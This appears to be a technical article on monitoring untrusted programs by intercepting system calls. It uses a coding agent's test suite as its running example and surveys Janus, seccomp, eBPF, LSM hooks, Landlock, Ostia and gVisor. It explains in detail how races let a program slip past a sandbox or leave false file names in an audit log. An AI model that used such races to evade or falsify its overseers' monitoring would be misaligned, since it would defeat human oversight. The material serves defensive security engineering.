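# Pitfalls of monitoring untrusted code by intercepting its system calls

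## System calls and how a monitor intercepts them

System call interposition is a way of watching or restricting a program from outside while it runs. A system call is a request from a running program to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. Interposition places a monitor between the program and the operating system to inspect each request. Developers use the technique for debugging and tracing faults. Other uses listed in *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) include security, forensic analysis and the emulation of one operating system on top of another.

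System call interception has been used for security since at least 1996, when Ian Goldberg, David Wagner and colleagues described Janus, a sandbox for untrusted programs. MIT's lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025) explain the motivation. Web browsers of the time passed PostScript documents to a viewer named Ghostscript, which allowed a document to read and write other files and start other programs, so opening a hostile document in effect meant running a stranger's code. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) described a rebuilt Janus and the mistakes that he and others had made, and his account is still the best introduction to what can go wrong.

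A similar case arises today with coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. Suppose an agent has changed how a software project handles dates, added some tests, and now runs the project's whole test suite. The tests open data files, write temporary ones, start other programs and connect to one or two servers. Because nobody has read all of this code, a monitor records what the tests do so that a developer can check afterwards which files they touched and which machines they contacted.

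### Processes, descriptors and arguments

A process is a running program together with its memory and other resources. It contains one or more threads, each of which runs its own sequence of instructions. The threads share the process's memory. On Linux, as Garfinkel points out, they can also share a table of open files and a current working directory, the folder from which the system interprets relative paths. One thread can therefore change something that another thread's request depends on.

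The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. Ordinary programs run outside it, in user space. They can compute and change their own memory freely, but they have no direct access to the disk, the network or the memory of other processes. To reach any of these, a program puts a system call's number and arguments into registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor, and executes a trap instruction. The trap transfers control to a fixed entry point in the kernel. The kernel does the work and returns a result, and the program continues.

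When one of the agent's tests opens the file `tests/data/dates.csv`, for example, the kernel finds the file, checks that the user may read it and adds an entry to the process's table of open files. It then gives the test the position of that entry, say 5, which is called a file descriptor. Later calls to read or close the file use this number instead of the path. Network connections have descriptors too. This helps a monitor because it can check paths when the program opens files and then let reads and writes through, as the notes from MIT suggest. But the monitor can't interpret a call to read from descriptor 5 unless it knows what entry 5 holds at that moment.

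System call arguments come in two forms, and much of the trouble with interposition starts from the difference. A value argument is a number that the program passes directly, such as a descriptor or a byte count. The kernel's trap handler copies it out of the register at once, so the monitor and the kernel work from the same number. A pointer argument is the address of data in the program's own memory, such as a file path, which does not fit in a register. Garfinkel explains that the kernel's code for each call fetches the path immediately before using it, not on entry to the kernel. To learn which file a call refers to, a monitor must also read the path from the untrusted program's memory, where it can change after the monitor has read it.

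### Recording a call and deciding on it

Some monitors only record calls, a passive form of interposition called tracing. The monitor in the test-suite example is one of these. Other monitors allow, change or refuse calls.

To refuse a system call, a monitor must hold it before the kernel starts to carry it out, and the process waits while the call is held. A monitor that only records calls can write its entry after the call has finished, so the entry can include the outcome, for instance that an open call succeeded and returned descriptor 5.

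Garfinkel thinks that recording a program's system calls is in some ways harder than sandboxing it, even though a recorder's mistakes do not let through anything that would otherwise have been stopped. The weaknesses that let a program evade a sandbox also let it mislead a tracer, but a sandbox can forbid calls that would make others hard to interpret. It can also ignore the risk of receiving more calls than it can analyse, because the program has to wait for it. A passive tracer has to interpret whatever calls arrive, at whatever rate. Garfinkel adds that people will often accept a slower program in return for a firm guarantee, but may be less willing to do so for a chance of noticing an intruder.

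If the developer only logs the agent's tests, the monitor cannot stop a test that does something obscure, and the log has to be good enough for someone to work out later what happened. Logging is therefore not just a weaker version of the same protection with fewer problems.

### One request through Janus

In the 2003 version of Janus, a kernel module, `mod_janus`, intercepts system calls, and a user-space program, `janus`, reads the policy and applies it. MIT's notes describe this split as common and sensible, because user-space code is easier to write and configure and a bug in it does less damage, while the kernel module can access state that no outside process could see.

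At startup, `janus` reads a policy file listing the files and network resources that the untrusted program may use, then creates a child process. The child closes all its inherited descriptors, `janus` attaches to it through `mod_janus`, and the child then loads and runs the untrusted program. The program therefore starts with no open files and has to make a call that Janus can check to get one. If the program starts more processes, `janus` attaches to them too and applies the same policy.

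Garfinkel follows a single request, an attempt to open a file named `foo`:

1. The process makes the call, and the trap takes it to the kernel's entry point for system calls.
2. A hook at the entry point diverts control to `mod_janus`, because opening a file counts as a sensitive operation.
3. `mod_janus` puts the process to sleep and notifies `janus` that a call is waiting.
4. `janus` wakes up, requests the details of the call from `mod_janus`, compares them with the policy and sends back its verdict.
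5. If the verdict is to allow, the kernel resumes the call in the normal way and opens the file. If it is to deny, the kernel abandons the call and the process receives an error.

Non-sensitive calls skip the middle steps. MIT's notes put reads and writes on open descriptors in this group, probably because programs make them constantly and the extra steps would slow the programs down.

Garfinkel compares Janus to a firewall, which regulates the packets that pass between two networks. The comparison is helpful, but it makes Janus look slightly more reliable than it is. A firewall forwards the same packet it inspected, whereas `janus` approves a description of a request, made up of an operation and a path, in step 4, and the kernel doesn't resolve that description to an actual file until step 5. Several of the faults Garfinkel reports occur because something changes between those two steps,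 or because `janus` and the kernel interpret the same description differently.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers judge such a mechanism by a standard from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported the work of a United States Air Force panel. The Air Force had set up the panel because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed that one of those people might be malicious and able to write and run their own programs. In response, it proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by a program to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

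Anderson requires three things of the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the attacker can alter gives no protection. It must always be invoked, because any programs that run without the check become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the other two conditions hold.

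The panel applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined a user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without that check, even when acting on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself was considered the monitor, then the monitor, including its supporting software, had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

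Interposition on system calls seems to do much better. The monitor runs in the kernel or in a separate process, and the hardware already keeps the untrusted program out of both. By contrast, according to the notes from MIT, a program can corrupt checks placed in a software library because the library shares its memory. Some fast modern monitors do run inside the traced process, but Gómez Moreno and colleagues, who study them, have to assume that an additional mechanism protects the monitor's memory. The check also appears to be unavoidable, since a program cannot open a file or a network connection without the kernel. The monitor can be small, too; `mod_janus` is well under 2,000 lines of C. The untrusted program needs no changes and can still write freely to its own memory.

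The figure of two thousand lines, however, covers only the interception module. It leaves out the policy program and the kernel code whose behaviour that program has to predict. Predicting that behaviour is the hard part. Garfinkel describes an error in how Janus tracked descriptors. Experienced Unix programmers had written that code and several other people had reviewed it, but the error went unnoticed for years until a rewrite exposed it.

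Interposition also satisfies "always invoked" less fully than it seems to. Anderson's requirement covers references to objects, such as a particular file, whereas interposition checks calls, and a call does not contain everything that determines which object it will reach. In an example from MIT's notes, whether the path `a/b/c` is acceptable depends on what `a` and `a/b` are. A monitor can therefore inspect every call and still misjudge the reference. Interposition is attractive because it is a retrofit, but Anderson's panel held that unless designers build security into a system from the start, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit".

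### Where a monitor can stand in Linux

Linux now has several places for a monitor, and they differ in what they would learn when the agent's test opens `tests/data/dates.csv`.

The oldest approach uses ptrace, the interface debuggers use. The Linux manual page *ptrace(2)* describes how one process can control another, stopping it on entry to each system call to inspect the arguments and again on exit to inspect the result. The controlling process can read the path from the test's memory and can change or block the call, but it has to attach to every thread separately, and the repeated stopping and starting is slow.

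A seccomp filter is a small program that runs inside the kernel each time the process makes a system call. According to the Linux manual pages' *seccomp(2)* entry, its input is essentially the call's number and up to six arguments, and it returns an action, such as allowing the call, making it fail with an error or killing the process. The filter cannot follow pointers, so for the test's open it would get the address of the path but not the path itself. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that filtering "isn't a sandbox" and presents it as a way to reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach.

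Seccomp notification, available since Linux 5.0, comes closest to the design of Janus. The filter passes the call to another process, the supervisor, and the kernel blocks the test until the supervisor replies. Before replying, the supervisor can read the path from the test's memory. But the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that the mechanism is not meant for implementing security policy. Its typical use is to let a container manager perform a privileged operation for a program inside the container.

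The audit subsystem only records what programs do. An administrator loads rules into the kernel, the kernel checks every program's system calls against them, and a service named auditd writes the resulting records to disk. According to the Linux manual page *audit.rules(7)*, the kernel evaluates system call rules when the call exits, and a rule can only specify whether to create an event.

eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, which verifies them first, and attach them to chosen points in the kernel's code. Many of these points are tracepoints, which kernel developers have placed at locations of interest, and an attached program runs each time execution reaches one, according to the eBPF Docs page *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_TRACEPOINT*. *Raw Tracepoints*, from Engineering Everything with eBPF, describes two generic tracepoints that cover the entry and exit of all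 system calls, so a single pair of programs could log every system call the tests make.

The Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework places its hooks deeper in the kernel. *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, describes these hooks as calls to checking functions, added at critical points in the kernel's code, close to where it uses an object. One hook checks permission on an inode, the kernel's internal record of a file, after the kernel has resolved the path to a particular file. The Janus project helped develop the framework, which entered the mainstream kernel in December 2003, the year of Garfinkel's paper.

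For a monitor that only logs the test suite's system calls, the audit subsystem or a pair of eBPF programs would be the natural choice, since neither has to hold each call until another process replies. To also stop the tests from contacting an outside server, the developer would have to add a mechanism at one of the points where a monitor can refuse a call.

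## Races between the monitor's reading and the kernel's use

When the agent's test opens `tests/data/dates.csv`, the monitor reads the path from the test's memory, and a moment later the kernel reads it from the same place. The path can change between the two reads, in which case the monitor approves or logs one file and the kernel opens another.

Security researchers usually call this race a time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) bug, and it is older than system call monitors. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate web browsers, describes the classic case. A privileged program checks a file by its path, for instance to see who owns it, and then opens it by the same path. Anyone who can rearrange the directories between the check and the open can make the path lead to a different file.

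With interposition, the monitor checks an operation before the kernel performs it, which leaves time for a race. Garfinkel describes the race as three events: the monitor permits an operation that relies on some shared state, the state changes so that the operation would now break the policy, and the kernel performs it anyway.

Such a race is possible when the monitor and the kernel each read the same state, another thread or process can write to that state, and no lock covers both reads. A lock is a marker that a thread must take before it touches certain shared data, and while one thread holds it, any other thread that wants it must wait. A lock held across both reads would keep other threads and processes from changing the state between them.

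For the test's open call, the events run in this order:

1. The test makes the call, with the address of the path in a register.
2. The monitor reads the text at that address and finds `tests/data/dates.csv`.
3. The monitor allows the call or writes its log entry.
4. The kernel copies the text at that address into its own memory.
5. The kernel follows the path through the directories to a file and opens it.

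The text of the path can change between steps 2 and 4. The directories and anything else that determines which file the text refers to can change until the kernel finishes following the path in step 5. A change before step 2 does no harm, because the monitor sees it too.

Suspending the caller while the monitor decides, as Janus does, doesn't prevent the race, because the change comes from another thread of the same program or from a different process, and those keep running. The change could also be accidental, for example if two tests run at the same time and use the same temporary directory.

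### Value arguments and pointer arguments

An argument passed by value cannot change between the monitor's reading and the kernel's use. Watson (2012), in *New approaches to operating system security extensibility*, points out that the monitor and the kernel both use the copy that the trap handler made. According to Garfinkel, a user-space process could alter that copy only through ptrace or another tracing interface.

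When an argument is a pointer, only the address is safe in this way, because the monitor and the kernel fetch the data it points to separately. Besides paths, Watson lists other data passed by pointer: network addresses, group membership lists, resource limits and the data a program reads or writes.

Garfinkel stresses that an argument race can happen only if something other than the calling thread has access to the memory that holds the argument. This could be another thread in the same process, a separate process that shares the memory, or a debugger, which can write to the memory of the process it controls.

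Checking the argument earlier or more carefully doesn't help, because the kernel doesn't use the monitor's copy. Working out the file's full name first doesn't help either. If the monitor keeps the full name in its own memory, the kernel won't read it, and if the monitor writes the name back into the program's memory, the other threads can change that too.

In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) counted 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 and found that 282 of them (69%) take at least one pointer to user memory. The pointer leads to a file name or file handle in 96 of these calls and to a network address in 8. Pointers to user memory are slightly more common among the calls that appear in the signatures of known attacks supplied with two monitoring tools, Falco (30 of 41 calls) and Tracee (14 of 19).

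These figures count kinds of call, not how often programs use each one or how often a race happens. Most of the other pointers refer to buffers and option structures, which security tools rarely record. But in a log of the test suite, the developer would look first for the calls that name a file or a network address.

A seccomp filter avoids argument races because it cannot follow pointers. The Linux kernel documentation describes attacks that exploit these races as common in interposition frameworks, and presents avoiding them as an advantage of seccomp.

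### State outside the arguments

Even if the text of the path stays the same, the kernel may open a different file from the one the monitor checked. Watson calls this a semantic race, in which the monitor and kernel read the same argument values but interpret them differently because something else has changed. In a syntactic race, they read different values.

The directory tree is the largest piece of shared state. Any process with the right permissions can change it, including processes the monitor isn't watching. Symbolic links cause the best-known problem. A symbolic link is a file that contains the path of another file, and the kernel normally follows it. A link that led to a permitted file when the monitor checked it may lead to a forbidden one by the time the kernel follows it.

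Many tools try to deal with this by following all the links in a path to get its canonical name, then comparing that name with the policy. Some also rewrite the call so that the kernel receives the canonical name. Garfinkel explains that neither method works because the kernel still has to walk through the directories in the canonical name one after another. Any of them could have become a link since the monitor resolved the name, so the kernel may reach a different file from the one the monitor checked. Garfinkel also describes three attempts to forbid the unsafe uses of links, each of which overlooked some other way to change what a path refers to.

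A relative path can also lead somewhere else if another process moves the current directory after the monitor has resolved the path. For example, `../data/dates.csv` starts by going up one level from the current directory, so after the move it can lead outside the area that the monitor checked. Garfinkel remarked in 2003 that researchers had studied this race much less than the one with symbolic links, although it didn't seem to be unique to system call monitors.

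The relative path `tests/data/dates.csv` can come to refer to a different file even if nothing in the file system changes, because its meaning depends on the current working directory, which threads can share. Separate processes can share it too, according to Debian's manual page for `clone`, the call that creates new threads and processes.

Suppose one thread of the test suite asks to open `tests/data/dates.csv` while another asks to change the current directory. The monitor may approve both requests because each is acceptable by itself, but together they can open a file that the monitor would have refused. This can happen even if the monitor correctly converts the relative path to an absolute one, because it uses the directory that was current when it checked, while the kernel uses whichever directory is current when it resolves the path. Garfinkel puts this race in a separate class because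 the threads share information about the process, whereas in the races over links and directories the processes share the file system.

File descriptors have the same problem, because processes can also share the table of open files. According to the manual page distributed by Arch Linux, the caller of `clone` decides whether two processes share this table. In Garfinkel's example, a policy allows a program to receive connections on a certain port over the network protocol TCP but not over UDP. The monitor looks up descriptor 7, finds a TCP socket and approves the call. If another thread then makes descriptor 7 refer to something else, the kernel applies the approved call to that instead.

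The number 7 never changed, because it is a value argument and so immune to the syntactic race. A monitor can rely on having the same number as the kernel, but what the number stands for may still change before the kernel uses it.

This race is also separate from the bookkeeping error that went unnoticed in Janus for years. Janus kept its own record of the program's descriptors, which could become wrong because the developers had overlooked one of the ways a program can duplicate a descriptor. They fixed this by having Janus query the kernel for what each descriptor referred to. The result is correct when the kernel returns it, but if threads share the descriptor table, it can be out of date by the time the kernel carries out the call.

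Garfinkel had no general solution for multithreaded programs. The 2003 version of Janus did not support them, and he knew of no other monitor with a user-space policy program that had solved the problem. He noted that relatively few Linux programs used threads at the time. Today the same restriction would exclude many programs, including any test suite that runs its tests in parallel threads.

### Wrong permissions, wrong records and lost substitutions

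For some years, many developers considered these races a theoretical worry. Watson wrote a 2007 workshop paper, later expanded in his dissertation, to change that view and, by his own account, to discredit system call wrappers as a way of adding security to an operating system. He uses "wrapper" to mean a monitor that runs inside the kernel or is called from it, before and after each system call. He found at least one such flaw in 16 of the 23 Unix wrappers that came with one research toolkit. The sound ones he describes relied only on the call's number or on the kernel's own record of the process's privileges. In 2010, the consulting firm matousec.com reported that races of this kind affected 35 Windows anti-virus products.

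Watson also distinguished the races by what the monitor was doing when it went wrong. In the familiar case, the check-to-use race in the narrow sense, the monitor checks an acceptable request but the kernel carries out an unacceptable one, so the program gets access that the policy denies.

In an audit-to-use race, the monitor records one set of arguments and the kernel acts on another. The log entry is therefore wrong, but no one has gained any permission from the monitor.

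A replacement race, which Watson abbreviates as TORTTOU, affects monitors that change calls instead of refusing them. For example, a monitor might redirect a test's output to a scratch folder by substituting a different path. If the substitute sits in memory that the test's other threads can write to, one of them can overwrite it before the kernel reads it, and the redirection fails. Watson considers this race unique to wrappers, and he knew of no earlier research on either this race or the audit race.

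For a monitor that only records, the audit-to-use race matters most. The monitor on the agent's test suite grants no permissions and substitutes no arguments. It only produces a log, and a developer reading that log afterwards cannot tell a false entry from a true one. Houssel and colleagues give the example of a program that opens a suspicious file while the trace contains a harmless file name. A gap in the log might prompt someone to ask what was missing, but a plausible file name would not.

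A race remains if the monitor waits until the call has finished and then reads the path from the program's memory. The program can change the path after the kernel reads it and before the monitor does. Watson found audit races both in wrappers that read the arguments before the call and in wrappers that read them after it.

The call number, the arguments passed by value and the result in a log entry are reliable because the monitor and the kernel share them. If the log shows that a test made an open call and received descriptor 5, the developer can trust that it did. The file name is less reliable because the monitor read it from the test's memory, and the kernel may have read a different name.

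The pair of eBPF programs that could log every call in the test suite is vulnerable to this race. Houssel and colleagues conclude that all methods of tracing system calls are, including ptrace and eBPF programs that attach to the entry of a call. They consider changing file names and network addresses enough to hide major steps of an attack.

Errors in the log can spread to other software that relies on it. Provenance systems combine recorded events into a graph showing which process read or changed which file, and investigators follow the connections to work out how an intrusion unfolded. One false path adds a connection that never existed to the graph and leaves out the real one. Houssel and colleagues found that earlier surveys and systems mostly took event recording for granted, and that none had assessed whether the recorded events were intact.

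### Why the monitor cannot simply lock the state

The kernel faces the same hazards, because other processors may be running threads that use the same files and tables while it carries out a call. It copies the arguments into its own memory before using them and locks the objects it works with, so that they don't change between its own check and its use. These measures don't protect a monitor at the entry to the system call. At that point the kernel hasn't yet followed the path, so it has no particular file to lock, and by the time it takes a lock, the monitor has already finished.

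Watson treats the races as a consequence of the architecture. Even if the monitor's own code has no bugs, the combination of monitor and kernel will still be unsafe. Developers chose interposition because it keeps the monitor separate from the kernel and doesn't require changes to the kernel's code, but that separation also prevents the monitor from using the kernel's locks.

Interposition looks more like Anderson's reference monitor in diagrams than it is in practice. Diagrams of both show requests from a process passing through a checkpoint on their way to a file. Slides for a 2013 security lecture at the University of Cambridge note that there is "no time axis in neat picture". The kernel reads arguments and looks things up at several moments during a system call.

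FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, has a design in which one lock covers both the check and the operation being checked. *A Decade of OS Access-Control Extensibility* (Watson, 2013) describes how this works for a file write in FreeBSD's MAC Framework, which lets developers add security policies to the kernel. The kernel locks its internal record of the file, checks the write against the policies, performs the write and only then releases the lock. The framework's designers chose not to show the policies the data being written, because it is still in the program's memory, which the file lock does not protect, and any check of it would be unreliable.

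Linux's LSM hooks, which sit deeper in the kernel than the system call entry point, follow a similar idea, but sources differ over how well they prevent these races. *UNICORN* (2020), which describes a provenance-based intrusion detector, credits the hooks with eliminating them. Houssel and colleagues claim only that the hooks are more resistant to races, because the kernel has already copied the arguments when it reaches a hook. Watson argues that checks inside the kernel make it possible to avoid the races that come with interposition, but that the programmer still has to use locks properly.

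He gives an example in which running inside the kernel is not enough to prevent a race. The kauth framework, in Mac OS X and NetBSD, allows a check to consult a user-space process. The kernel cannot hold some of its locks while it waits for that process to answer, so it must release them, which makes a race possible again. Seccomp notification depends on an outside process in the same way, as Janus did.

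### The warning about seccomp notification

In seccomp notification, the supervisor can answer a waiting call by providing the result itself, in which case the kernel never runs the call, or by telling the kernel to continue. If it continues, the kernel runs the original call with whatever arguments it finds in the program's memory. The Linux manual pages warn that an attacker could rewrite those arguments while the call is waiting for the supervisor's answer. They conclude that supervisors must not use the mechanism to make security policy decisions, which would be "inherently race-prone".

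Michael Kerrisk added this passage to the Linux manual pages after Jann Horn of Google reported the problem, and kernel developers Christian Brauner and Kees Cook helped write it. In his note on the change, Kerrisk rightly describes the text as strongly worded, since the statement that the mechanism cannot implement a security policy ends with an exclamation mark.

The mechanism is safe when the supervisor gives a program extra abilities and leaves the restrictions to the kernel. The Linux manual pages give the example of a program in a container that tries to mount a file system (attach it to the directory tree). If the program lacks the privilege to mount that kind of file system, the container manager can mount it on the program's behalf. If the program has the privilege, the manager tells the kernel to continue the call. The kernel still applies its usual checks if the arguments then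 change, so the program gains nothing by changing them. A supervisor may therefore let a call continue only if it is sure that the kernel or some other mechanism will block any forbidden call that changed arguments could produce.

The Linux kernel documentation advises the supervisor to copy all the arguments into its own memory before making any decision, because a supervisor that read the path twice might see two different paths. Copying only makes the supervisor's own decision consistent. If the supervisor then tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads from the program's memory, not from the supervisor's copy.

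Mistakes can also occur without an attacker. A signal, a short message that interrupts a process, can make the program abandon the waiting call. If the program then reuses the memory that held the path, a supervisor reading the old address may get meaningless bytes. The program might even have ended and a new process taken over its ID, so that the supervisor reads the wrong process's memory. The Linux manual pages require the supervisor to check with the kernel, after each read and before using the result, that the original call is still waiting. If it is, the supervisor has read from the right process, but the path could still change before the kernel reads it.

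## Copying arguments and other ways to close the race

The race over a pointer argument exists because the monitor and the kernel read the program's memory separately. If both use a single copy that the untrusted program cannot write to, the kernel acts on exactly what the monitor checked. The published remedies differ mainly in who makes the copy and where it is kept. Some need no copy because they ignore the argument or move the check.

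### Copying into kernel memory

The 2003 version of Janus made the copy inside the kernel. Following Garfinkel's description, the test's call to open `tests/data/dates.csv` would go like this:

1. `mod_janus` traps the call and finds in a table that one of its arguments is a path in the program's memory.
2. It copies the path into a buffer in kernel memory reserved for the calling thread.
3. It changes the thread's pointer to lead to this buffer, and sets a flag that lets the kernel fetch the call's arguments from kernel memory.
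4. `janus` reads the path from the buffer and gives its verdict.
5. If the verdict is to allow, the kernel opens the path it finds in the buffer.

No thread of the test suite can write to kernel memory, so the path can't change between steps 4 and 5. Garfinkel liked this method because it is easy to verify, and it works even if the program has many threads. (Janus still refused multithreaded programs, because threads also share descriptors and a working directory.)

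The code for copying arguments made up about a quarter of `mod_janus`. Each call with a pointer argument needs its own entry in the table, although most of the arguments that matter are either paths or network addresses. The flag in step 3 is worrying because a program can normally have the kernel fetch arguments only from the program's own memory. If `mod_janus` set the flag but failed to redirect a pointer, perhaps one buried inside a larger structure, the program might gain access to kernel memory. Garfinkel and his collaborators also considered letting `janus` control the copying from user space, but decided against it because unprivileged users were meant to be able to run Janus, and this would have given them too much power over the kernel.

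Once the path was in the kernel, Janus could also use the kernel's own code to work out the full name. An earlier version did this in user space and made mistakes, because the same path can mean different things to different processes. On Linux, for example, `/proc/self` contains information about whichever process accesses it. Resolving the name in the kernel on behalf of the traced process avoided these mistakes and removed several hundred lines from the policy program.

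### Keeping the program's memory from changing

Earlier versions of Janus kept the arguments in the program's own memory but moved them to a region that the program could only read. This needs much less kernel code, and a tool named Subterfugue did it with ptrace alone, though very slowly. But a program can ask the kernel to make read-only memory writable again, or to put something else at the same address, so the monitor has to check every call that can do either. Garfinkel writes that the team abandoned the method because they were concerned about its speed and about whether they had restricted access to the region tightly enough.

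A monitor can also leave the arguments where they are and verify that nothing else can write to them. Linux describes each process's memory in the `/proc` directory, so the monitor can look up the region that holds the path and refuse the call if the region is shared. If the region is a private mapping of a file, it can still reflect changes to the file until the process first writes to the region. The monitor can prevent this by reading the data and writing it back unchanged, which forces the kernel to give the process its own copy.

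This check requires no kernel changes, but it fails for multithreaded programs. Their threads share all of their memory, so none of their arguments are private, and a monitor that required private memory would have to forbid threads. In 2003, Garfinkel thought this restriction was acceptable for many programs.

gVisor's *Security Model*, part of the documentation for an open-source sandbox, makes a broader claim. It holds that sandboxes which use ptrace to inspect and authorize calls cannot avoid check-to-use races at all unless they disable multithreading. That fits what Garfinkel found for shared descriptors and working directories, but it is too strong for arguments. A monitor can stop the other threads while it reads an argument and keep them stopped until the kernel has read it too. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a sandbox that does this for one kind of call.

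### Deciding without the argument

A seccomp filter avoids the race because it never reads the program's memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a filter can still, for example, reject abnormally large sizes or permit only some of the operations combined in a single networking call.

For the agent's tests, a filter could forbid all internet connections, because a program passes the socket type by value. It could not allow connections to only one test server, because the program passes the server's address by pointer. For the same reason, it could not let the tests open `dates.csv` while keeping them from opening the developer's private keys. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2024) describes this as the difference between filtering raw arguments and controlling access to kernel objects such as files and sockets. A filter works well for blocking calls that the tests should never make, whatever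 the target, but rules about particular files or servers need another mechanism.

### Having a trusted process perform the operation

Janus approved a call and then let the program go ahead with it. Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004), in *Ostia*, had a trusted helper process make the call instead and give the program the result. (They call the helper an "agent", in a sense that has nothing to do with AI.) Under this design, which they call delegation, the test would open its file as follows:

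1. The test makes the call. A small kernel module blocks it and passes control to a library that Ostia has loaded into the test's memory.
2. The library sends the path to the helper in a message.
3. The helper compares the path in the message with the policy.
4. If the policy permits it, the helper opens the file itself.
5. The helper passes the open descriptor back to the test, which then reads the file directly.

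The helper checks and uses its own copy of the path, which the test can't change. The library is in the test's memory, so hostile code could alter it, but security doesn't depend on the library because the kernel module blocks direct calls and the helper checks every request it receives.

Delegation also protects some of the state outside the arguments. When the helper opens a file, the kernel uses the helper's working directory and descriptors, which the program's threads cannot change. Each process has its own helper. Threads of one program are supposed to share a working directory, so their helpers pick up changes to it from each other, but only between requests. Ostia could therefore run multithreaded programs, which, according to Garfinkel and colleagues, no filtering sandbox of the time supported.

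The file system is still shared with every other process on the machine, so a helper that checked a path and then simply opened it would be as exposed to changed links as any carelessly written program. Garfinkel had described a safe procedure in the Janus paper. The program follows the path one directory at a time, looks at each link before following it, and relies on the fact that no other process can change its working directory. Janus could not rely on untrusted programs to open files this way, but in Ostia only the helper has to.

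The helper has to match the process it serves, including its user identity, working directory and default file permissions. A process cannot delegate `execve` because the call replaces the calling program with a new one, and a helper cannot do that for another process. The developers therefore added to the kernel module a version of `execve` that starts a program from an open descriptor instead of a path.

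Ostia's kernel module has about 200 lines of C, compared with 1,400 for `mod_janus`, and took a few days to write instead of many weeks. Garfinkel and colleagues considered this important because a bug in the kernel can expose the whole machine, whereas a bug in the user-space part generally just makes the sandbox ineffective. But Ostia was slower than Janus in most of their tests, which they ran on a laptop with a 1.8 GHz Pentium 4 processor:

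| Task | No sandbox | Janus | Ostia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open one file | 3.92 µs | 20.42 µs | 31.16 µs |
| Serve 5,000 web pages | 10.85 s | 10.88 s | 10.90 s |
| Unpack and build the gzip program | 8.12 s | 8.78 s | 10.11 s |
| Open and close a million files, using 100 processes | 3.91 s | 375.96 s | 31.87 s |

Janus did so badly in the last test because one monitor process had to handle all 100 programs, while Ostia had a helper for each. Of the tests, the build is the most like running a test suite, and Ostia made it 24.5% slower. In 2004, Ostia's developers presented this as a worst case and thought it tolerable because people seldom built untrusted software. A coding agent may build and test software many times in one task, so this kind of workload is now fairly ordinary.

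gVisor takes delegation much further by putting a second kernel between the program and Linux. This kernel, the Sentry, is a user-space program written in the language Go. It reimplements Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems and network stack. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, the Sentry never passes a program's call through to the host machine's kernel. If a program asks for its own process ID, for example, the Sentry looks up the answer in its own table and the host kernel isn't involved. If a program waits for data from another program in the sandbox, the Sentry may make a host call to do the waiting, but it is a different call from the one the program made.

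In this design the monitor acts as the program's kernel. The Sentry interprets the call itself, so the host kernel doesn't need to read the path from the program's memory a second time. For files on the host, a separate process called the Gofer supplies the Sentry with open descriptors, much as Ostia's helper did.

The sandbox reduces compatibility and speed. A program in it cannot use any Linux feature that the Sentry doesn't reimplement. In a post about running the sandbox at the company Ant, gVisor (2021) reported that intercepting a call added about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 nanoseconds for a native call. Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, announced a faster way to intercept calls but still listed interception among the most fundamental performance challenges of gVisor's security model.

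This should affect programs that mostly compute less, since gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no additional overhead for ordinary memory access. However, the guide's timings are a poor basis for estimating overhead today because they come from the old ptrace-based method, which had by far the highest overhead. When Junior (2026), in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, asked on the gVisor mailing list why his measurements differed, Zach Koopmans replied that the guide was about six years old and needed updating.

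### Checking at the object

The kernel already copies the path into its own memory, so a check can run after that copy is made, as checks at LSM hooks do. Such a check applies to the inode that the kernel is about to use, so later changes to the path in the program's memory have no effect.

Landlock makes this kind of check available to programs without administrator rights. A program creates a set of rules listing the files and ports it needs to keep using, then applies the set to itself. The kernel enforces the rules on that program and on any process it starts afterwards. A child process can add restrictions but cannot remove any. The rules don't affect other processes that were already running, so a developer's tool would have to apply them before it launched the first test.

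Salaün, who created Landlock, argues against relying on a user-space broker that filters and forwards system calls. The broker has to mirror the kernel's state and behaviour, and any mistake or race there can become a vulnerability. Landlock's rules refer to kernel objects instead. Suppose the rules let the tests read only the project's folder, and something replaces `dates.csv` with a link to a private key outside that folder while an open call is in progress. If the kernel follows the link, it reaches the key's inode, finds no rule that allows access, and denies the call.

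Most of these checks happen when a program opens a file. *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026), part of the kernel documentation, explains that the resulting rights stay attached to the file descriptor, even if the program passes it to a process that Landlock doesn't restrict. For instance, a program that is allowed to write to a file but not shorten it can't get around this limit by opening the file and then shortening it through the descriptor.

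Landlock offers a fixed list of rights, which its developers have extended over time. In 2024 its network rules covered only two TCP operations, connecting to a port and binding to one. The rules cannot run code or communicate with user space, because Salaün wanted to stop them leaking information about the kernel or other policies. A rule therefore can't give the tests network access that ends when they finish installing packages.

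Landlock also logs the accesses it denies, with the cause and the owner of the policy. That log would show the developer which files the tests tried and failed to reach, but not the files they were allowed to open, which is most of what the developer wants from a log.

### Recording after the kernel's copy

A tool that records calls can use the same points inside the kernel. In *Some Musings on Common (eBPF) Linux Tracing Bugs*, Dileo (2021), a security auditor at the consulting firm NCC Group, writes that, for accurate records, "you probably shouldn't be hooking the actual syscalls". He recommends attaching an eBPF program to an LSM hook, tracepoint or internal kernel function that runs after the kernel has copied the argument, and reading the kernel's copy.

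The documentation for Tetragon, a monitoring tool that uses eBPF, has an example of this. *Hook points* shows how to attach a program to `fd_install`, a kernel function that runs whenever a process receives a new file descriptor. The program gets the descriptor's number and the kernel's object for the open file. In the agent's test, it would receive the number 5 and the file that 5 now refers to.

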